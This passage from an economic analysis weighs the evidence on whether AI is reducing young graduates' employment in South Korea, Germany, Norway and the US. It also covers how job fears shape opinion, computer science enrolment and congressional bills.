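Something other than population decline has clearly reduced young people's employment in information services and software. In professional services, which many graduates want to enter, population decline may explain most of the fall.

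The losses don't seem to have sped up as AI improved. In October 2025 the bank estimated the losses in highly exposed occupations at about 200,000 over three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder*. That is about 67,000 a year, the same pace as 268,000 over four years, though the two papers may classify exposure differently.

The unemployment figures are also less alarming than the job count. Unemployment among young people with a university degree averaged 8.2% from 2019 to 2022 and 7% afterwards. Among those with less education it fell further, from 8% to 5.4%. Graduates lost ground relative to others even though their own rate fell, which can easily happen when fewer young people are competing for work. On a broader measure that includes people who want more work than they have, graduates now do worse than others, at 9.4% against 8.5% (Hong,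 2026, *AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리…4년간 26만개 감소*).

Hong also reports that, unlike in France and the United States, more young people in South Korea were leaving jobs as well as fewer entering them, and some of those who left became unemployed. Temporary contracts may be part of the reason. *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality* (Jun, 2026) describes a later Bank of Korea report, which found that more young people had gone into temporary or daily work since 2023. If protected staff keep their jobs and beginners get only short contracts, a slowdown will cause more young people to leave work as well as fewer to be hired.

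The bank found that employment of young workers fell most in industries that use AI to automate work, while losses were limited where AI assists people. This matches the American payroll study, but the pattern may not be a reliable sign of AI's effect. When Meng and Chen looked for the same difference in the US household survey, it was small enough to be due to chance, and they found a difference at least as large when they compared 2022 with the years before it.

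The Bank of Korea doesn't call AI the main cause. Oh Sam-il, who leads its employment research team, said it was more reasonable to see AI as speeding up or amplifying changes in hiring that were already under way. The paper lists the end of pandemic overhiring, remote work and a growing preference for experienced recruits. A separate Bank of Korea paper, described in The Asia Business Daily's *Narrowed Job Market for 20s*, attributes 40% of the gap in regular employment between people in their twenties and those in their thirties to that preference. AI could be partly responsible for the preference if firms no longer need beginners for routine work.

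South Korea's growth has also come from an industry that employs few beginners. Jun reports that semiconductor and other IT manufacturing creates relatively few regular jobs, while most regular hiring still takes place in services and other manufacturing. Output can rise quickly without helping most graduates. Hong (2026) reports in *AI가 만든 일자리 25만개⋯신입사원 몫은 줄었다* that jobs highly exposed to generative AI increased by 247,000 in the three years from 2023, but people in their twenties held fewer of them in every part of the country.

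### German employers' expectations

In a June 2026 survey by the Ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, about half of German firms expected lower pay for graduates with under five years' experience. The survey covers employers' expectations and doesn't show that pay or graduate hiring has fallen.

Firms' expectations about AI also depend heavily on the question asked. Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France report on a survey of some 7,000 French firms, which expected AI to moderately reduce employment over three years. But in a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) analysed, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. Both findings could be right, since a growing company may hire more people while believing it would have hired more without AI.

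Using American records, Meng and Chen found that the earnings of newly hired 22- to 24-year-olds in stable work rose by about 1% in industries exposed to AI and 5% in others. After they subtracted the corresponding gap among older workers, the remaining difference was about 3%, which could be due to chance.

Lower pay could protect some jobs. Suppose a German trainee costs a firm €46,000 a year, and AI reduces the value of her work from €50,000 to €44,000. The firm will no longer hire her at €46,000, but it might at €42,000. She would be worse off than earlier graduates but would still get the experience. If pay can't fall, perhaps because a collective agreement fixes the starting salary, the firm is more likely to cut the post.

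Germany also has an obvious alternative explanation for weak graduate prospects, because its economy shrank in both 2023 and 2024. Across the euro area, unemployment among people aged 25 to 29 barely changed, from 8.9% at the start of 2023 to 9% at the start of 2026, according to the ECB (2026), and their employment growth had recently picked up.

### Use of AI and losses across countries

In 2025, 35% of Norway's workers used generative AI, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average of 15%. But *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers there found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. Neighbouring Sweden, where fewer people use AI, does show a decline. If AI were the main cause everywhere, young workers should be doing worst where people use it most. How employers use AI may matter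 more than how many people use it, or Norway's economy may have hidden the effect.

| Country | Data | Result for young workers | Main rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Firms and occupations, 2021–25 | Exposed firms cut employment, mainly in junior posts | End of the pandemic hiring boom |
| France | Permanent hires and terminations in over 1,500 occupations | Both fell in exposed jobs, with hires at ages 21–29 down nearly 30% | General hiring slowdown, which job protection shifts to outsiders |
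| South Korea | Pension records and a household survey, 2022–26 | 285,000 fewer jobs at ages 15–29, 94% of them in exposed sectors | Shrinking young population |
| Germany | Survey of firms' expectations, June 2026 | About half of firms expected lower graduate pay, which is not a measured outcome | Weak economy |

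## How job fears affect views on AI, choice of degree and politics

Many people blame AI for young workers' losses, and that belief has effects whether or not it is correct. In experiments, people who read that AI will destroy jobs become more supportive of government action in general, but of few specific policies. Computer science enrolment at American four-year colleges has fallen by about a fifth in two years, and fear of AI is probably one reason. Members of Congress have responded to job fears with a series of bills, most of which would do little for graduates looking for a first job.

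### What happens when people hear that AI will take jobs

Ordinary surveys can't show whether fear of job losses changes people's views or choices. Someone who distrusts large companies may both expect job losses and want strict rules for AI, without either belief causing the other. To test for an effect, researchers give randomly chosen people a gloomy account of AI and compare their answers with the other participants'.

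In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Some read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician. The others read nothing, and 64% of them wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how much each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

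| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |

The pessimistic statement had much less influence on which policies people wanted. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, so simply thinking about AI may have raised it. The exception was a tax on robots, which people who had read the pessimistic statement supported more than those who had read the optimistic one.

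About 43% of participants said they would sign an online petition on the subject, but only about 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by about three points.

An earlier experiment found even less of an effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told different groups of Americans that AI able to replace many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed the most believable. None of the dates meaningfully changed support for retraining or a universal basic income. The survey had 2,440 respondents but dates from March 2024, and an early date would probably sound more plausible now.

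Seeing AI do their work may change workers' views more than reading a forecast. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and co-authors, in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video changed support for an automation tax and AI regulation, which would hold the technology back, but not for ordinary redistribution. Correlational evidence from Britain points slightly the other way. According to *What is Work For?* (2026), workers who expect AI to replace them lean further left on economic questions, but only in some groups, and by about 0.12 standard deviations in one of them.

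The fear may also make people lose faith in politics. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed a survey of about 37,000 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI replaces jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology than those who thought it creates them. In an American experiment with 400 people, those given an account of AI replacing jobs also had less trust in democratic institutions than those given an account of AI creating jobs. The sample is small, and the difference could come from the job-creating account raising trust as well as from the job-replacing one lowering it.

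### Boos at graduation ceremonies

Young people have other reasons to dislike AI. Pew Research Center finds that adults under 30 are the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. They are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it. But fear for jobs doesn't always make people uneasy about using AI. In the August 2026 poll by Axios and Generation Lab, 71% of 18- to 34-year-olds were at least as comfortable with it as a year earlier.

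In May 2026, students at several American graduation ceremonies booed speakers who praised AI. According to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), students at the University of Central Florida booed the property executive Gloria Caulfield on 8 May after she called AI "the next industrial revolution". The next day the music executive Scott Borchetta told booing students at Middle Tennessee State University to "deal with it". On 15 May, graduates of the University of Arizona repeatedly booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

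Jobs were clearly part of the reason. Sami Wargo, who had applied for about 30 jobs without success, told the Associated Press that she had joined the booing at Marquette University, where an AI expert from Adobe was speaking. She thought the choice of speaker was tone deaf when AI was threatening her class's jobs, Newsday reports. But Olivia Malone, an Arizona graduate who was going to law school, objected mainly that the university had penalised students for using AI and then invited a champion of it. People near her were shouting about Schmidt's name appearing in files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Being named in the files does not in itself imply wrongdoing.

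Other graduates who spoke to NPR about the boos mentioned environmental damage, harm to minority communities and the enrichment of billionaires. At Glendale Community College in Arizona, students booed because an AI system had read out the wrong names. The protests are therefore weak evidence about job fears in particular, and a handful of ceremonies can't show how graduates felt elsewhere.

### Why the belief can outrun the losses

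Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. In 2024, workers in a New York Fed survey had put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% over one year, which is equivalent to

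1 − 0.87² ≈ 24%

over two. So workers now see AI alone as nearly as large a risk as all causes together were in 2024.

People who don't use AI at work put the risk at 18% on average, but 53% of them put it below 5%. If that 53% averaged 2%, the others must have averaged about 36%.

Hartley and colleagues then found no statistically significant change in job advertisements or layoffs in occupations more exposed to AI. They conclude that the fears have not come true so far. The test is reasonable for people who already have jobs, but much less informative about graduates, who worry about not getting hired. The advertisement data also end in February 2025, and the result depends on the measure used. With Anthropic's observed-use scores, advertisements fell by a statistically significant 11% for each ten-point rise in predicted adoption. The researchers discount this estimate because firms that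 are already cutting costs may use AI more.

Employers' announcements help explain why the belief is so common. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier. That was 21% of the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, and the cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month, or under 1% of that total.

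The announcements also rely on the reasons employers choose to give, and they leave out reduced hiring. News coverage can therefore exaggerate how many layoffs AI causes while understating its effect on beginners.

The fear may yet prove justified. Within the same broad occupation, people who used AI for ten more hours a week put their risk of losing their job to it about three points higher. The more fearful users were more likely to use it for programming and less likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think these users have watched AI do the central part of their job. They may know what it can do before their employers have reorganised around it, or they may overlook how much of their work it can't do. The researchers say they can't tell from their data which is true. Forecasts made in March 2026 run until March 2028, so it is too early to call them wrong.

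### Students leaving computer science

The clearest change in behaviour is in students' choice of degree. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) puts enrolment in four-year computer science programmes at 148,886 in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) gives preliminary figures for autumn 2026, which show a further fall of 12.4% in computing at four-year colleges, while health subjects grew by 6.2%. If enrolment in MarketWatch's figures fell at the same rate, it would be about 181,000, which is 22% lower than in 2024 but 21% higher than in 2018.

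In a survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 16% of students said they had changed their main subject because of AI's possible impact, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026). The share was 25% among technology students. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the think tank Economic Innovation Group, point out that the survey didn't ask which way students had moved. The figures would therefore include a history student who switched to data science to prepare for AI.

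Others stay in computing but look for fields that seem less exposed to AI. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one student who had moved from software engineering towards cybersecurity because they believed AI was worse at it. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) found that generative AI had hardly affected high-school students' decisions to study computing, but it came out before the latest fall in enrolment.

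Analysts disagree about whether students are avoiding subjects exposed to AI in general. Goldman Sachs scored more than 180 subjects by the risk AI poses to the jobs their graduates enter. It found students moving from risky subjects to safer ones in 2025–26, with no such pattern before 2024–25 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *College students are voting with their feet on AI*). Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that enrolment in the most exposed degrees had risen by 8% since 2017.

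Both analyses show computer science shrinking and engineering growing. They differ largely because Goldman treats engineering as fairly safe, while Eckhardt and Goldschlag used 2023 ratings that class it as highly exposed. A comparison that starts in 2017 also includes years before ChatGPT when computing was growing. When Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared 2024 with 2025, more exposed degrees did somewhat worse, though the result fell just short of statistical significance.

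Fear of AI is unlikely to be the only cause. Mehran Sahami, who chairs Stanford's computer science department, told MarketWatch (2026) that layoffs at large technology companies had also put students off. Enrolment boomed and collapsed around the dot-com crash too, then recovered. In *Adapting to AI*, Chuan et al. (2026) registered an experiment that may provide better evidence. They will tell randomly chosen students how AI has changed various occupations and then follow their courses and careers.

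The fear could eventually reduce the supply of beginners, but it can't explain much of the fall in their employment so far, because the class of 2026 started university before ChatGPT, when computing was still growing. The large size of that class is another reason its programmers are struggling.

Suppose 100 computing graduates now compete for 80 jobs, and the graduating class later shrinks to 78. Every graduate can find a job if there are still 80, but only 64% can if AI has reduced the number to 50. Aaron Reed, who runs Neumont University, expects falling enrolment could create a shortage of graduates, though he has a financial interest in attracting students. Students of other subjects may fill some of the gap. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes professors who are busier than ever teaching AI to people from other departments.

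A smaller graduating class will also make employment figures harder to interpret. From about 2028, the number of young programmers could fall because fewer people trained, and researchers could mistake this for AI replacing young programmers. Rising starting salaries would suggest a shortage of candidates rather than replacement by AI.

### The bills in Congress

Worry about jobs is more bipartisan than other worries about AI, according to the polling firm Verasight. Several bills also have sponsors from both parties. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* lists six bills on AI and work from the year to mid-March 2026, mostly about collecting data and supporting training, but later proposals go further.

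| Proposal | Main measure | Likely help for a graduate seeking a first job |
|---|---|---|
| Warner and Hawley, November 2025 | Large companies and federal agencies report layoffs related to AI | None directly, but possibly better data |
| Kelly, September 2026 | A tax on large technology companies pays for training, paid work with a credential and a stronger safety net | Possibly a paid first job |
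| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | Uncertain, and mostly in the future |
| Wyden, October 2026 | Unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, twice as long as now, if joblessness jumps | Little, as most have no claim |

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote the best-known reporting bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions on 5 November 2025. As of 3 August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected AI bills (2026) listed only one enacted law, which covers intimate images published without consent.

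Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) argues that "good policy starts with good data". But it is hard to tell which cuts AI caused. If a firm buys AI tools in a year of weak sales and leaves ten analyst posts empty, it could plausibly blame AI for all ten or for none. A count of layoffs alone would also miss the fall in hiring. Three states already require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs, so their experience may show how honestly companies report it.

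The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports that it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill is separate from the one on mass unemployment described in Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

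Senator Ron Wyden's bill, described in CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, would lengthen unemployment benefits when national unemployment rises enough. It is much better suited to mass layoffs than to a shortage of first jobs, which might never raise unemployment that far.

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

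### Acting before the cause is known

Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes Jason Goldman, a supporter and former White House chief digital officer, who says he built internet platforms early in his career and saw policy follow years after the consequences. Delays in policy are particularly harmful to graduates, because a bad start can reduce their earnings for a decade. Proof also takes time, and the strongest study of AI adoption and junior hiring uses data that end in mid-2025.

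The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, replies that job losses from AI don't appear in employment records. It cites an analysis of American industries up to August 2025, which found no meaningful link between exposure to AI and layoffs. This is a good argument against emergency measures for mass unemployment, but it is weak evidence about entry-level hiring.

The better reason for caution is that different causes need different remedies. If high interest rates are responsible, hiring should recover as rates fall, and a programmer who has retrained as a nurse will have given up years of preparation unnecessarily. If remote work is responsible, beginners need more time beside experienced colleagues, which a tax on AI won't provide. But if AI is responsible and governments wait for lower interest rates to revive hiring, several more graduating classes will miss out on entry-level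 jobs.

Some measures would help whatever the cause of weak graduate hiring. A subsidy for first jobs, for example, makes beginners cheaper to hire whether firms are short of credit or considering AI instead. But it also pays for people firms would have hired anyway. If a subsidy of $5,000 per graduate raises hiring from 100 to 110, it costs $550,000, or $55,000 for each extra job.

Retraining depends much more on the right diagnosis, because someone has to predict which jobs will last. It was also the most popular response among adults in the United States and Canada in a Northeastern University survey, according to PYMNTS's *Retraining Emerges as Leading Response to AI Job Disruption*.
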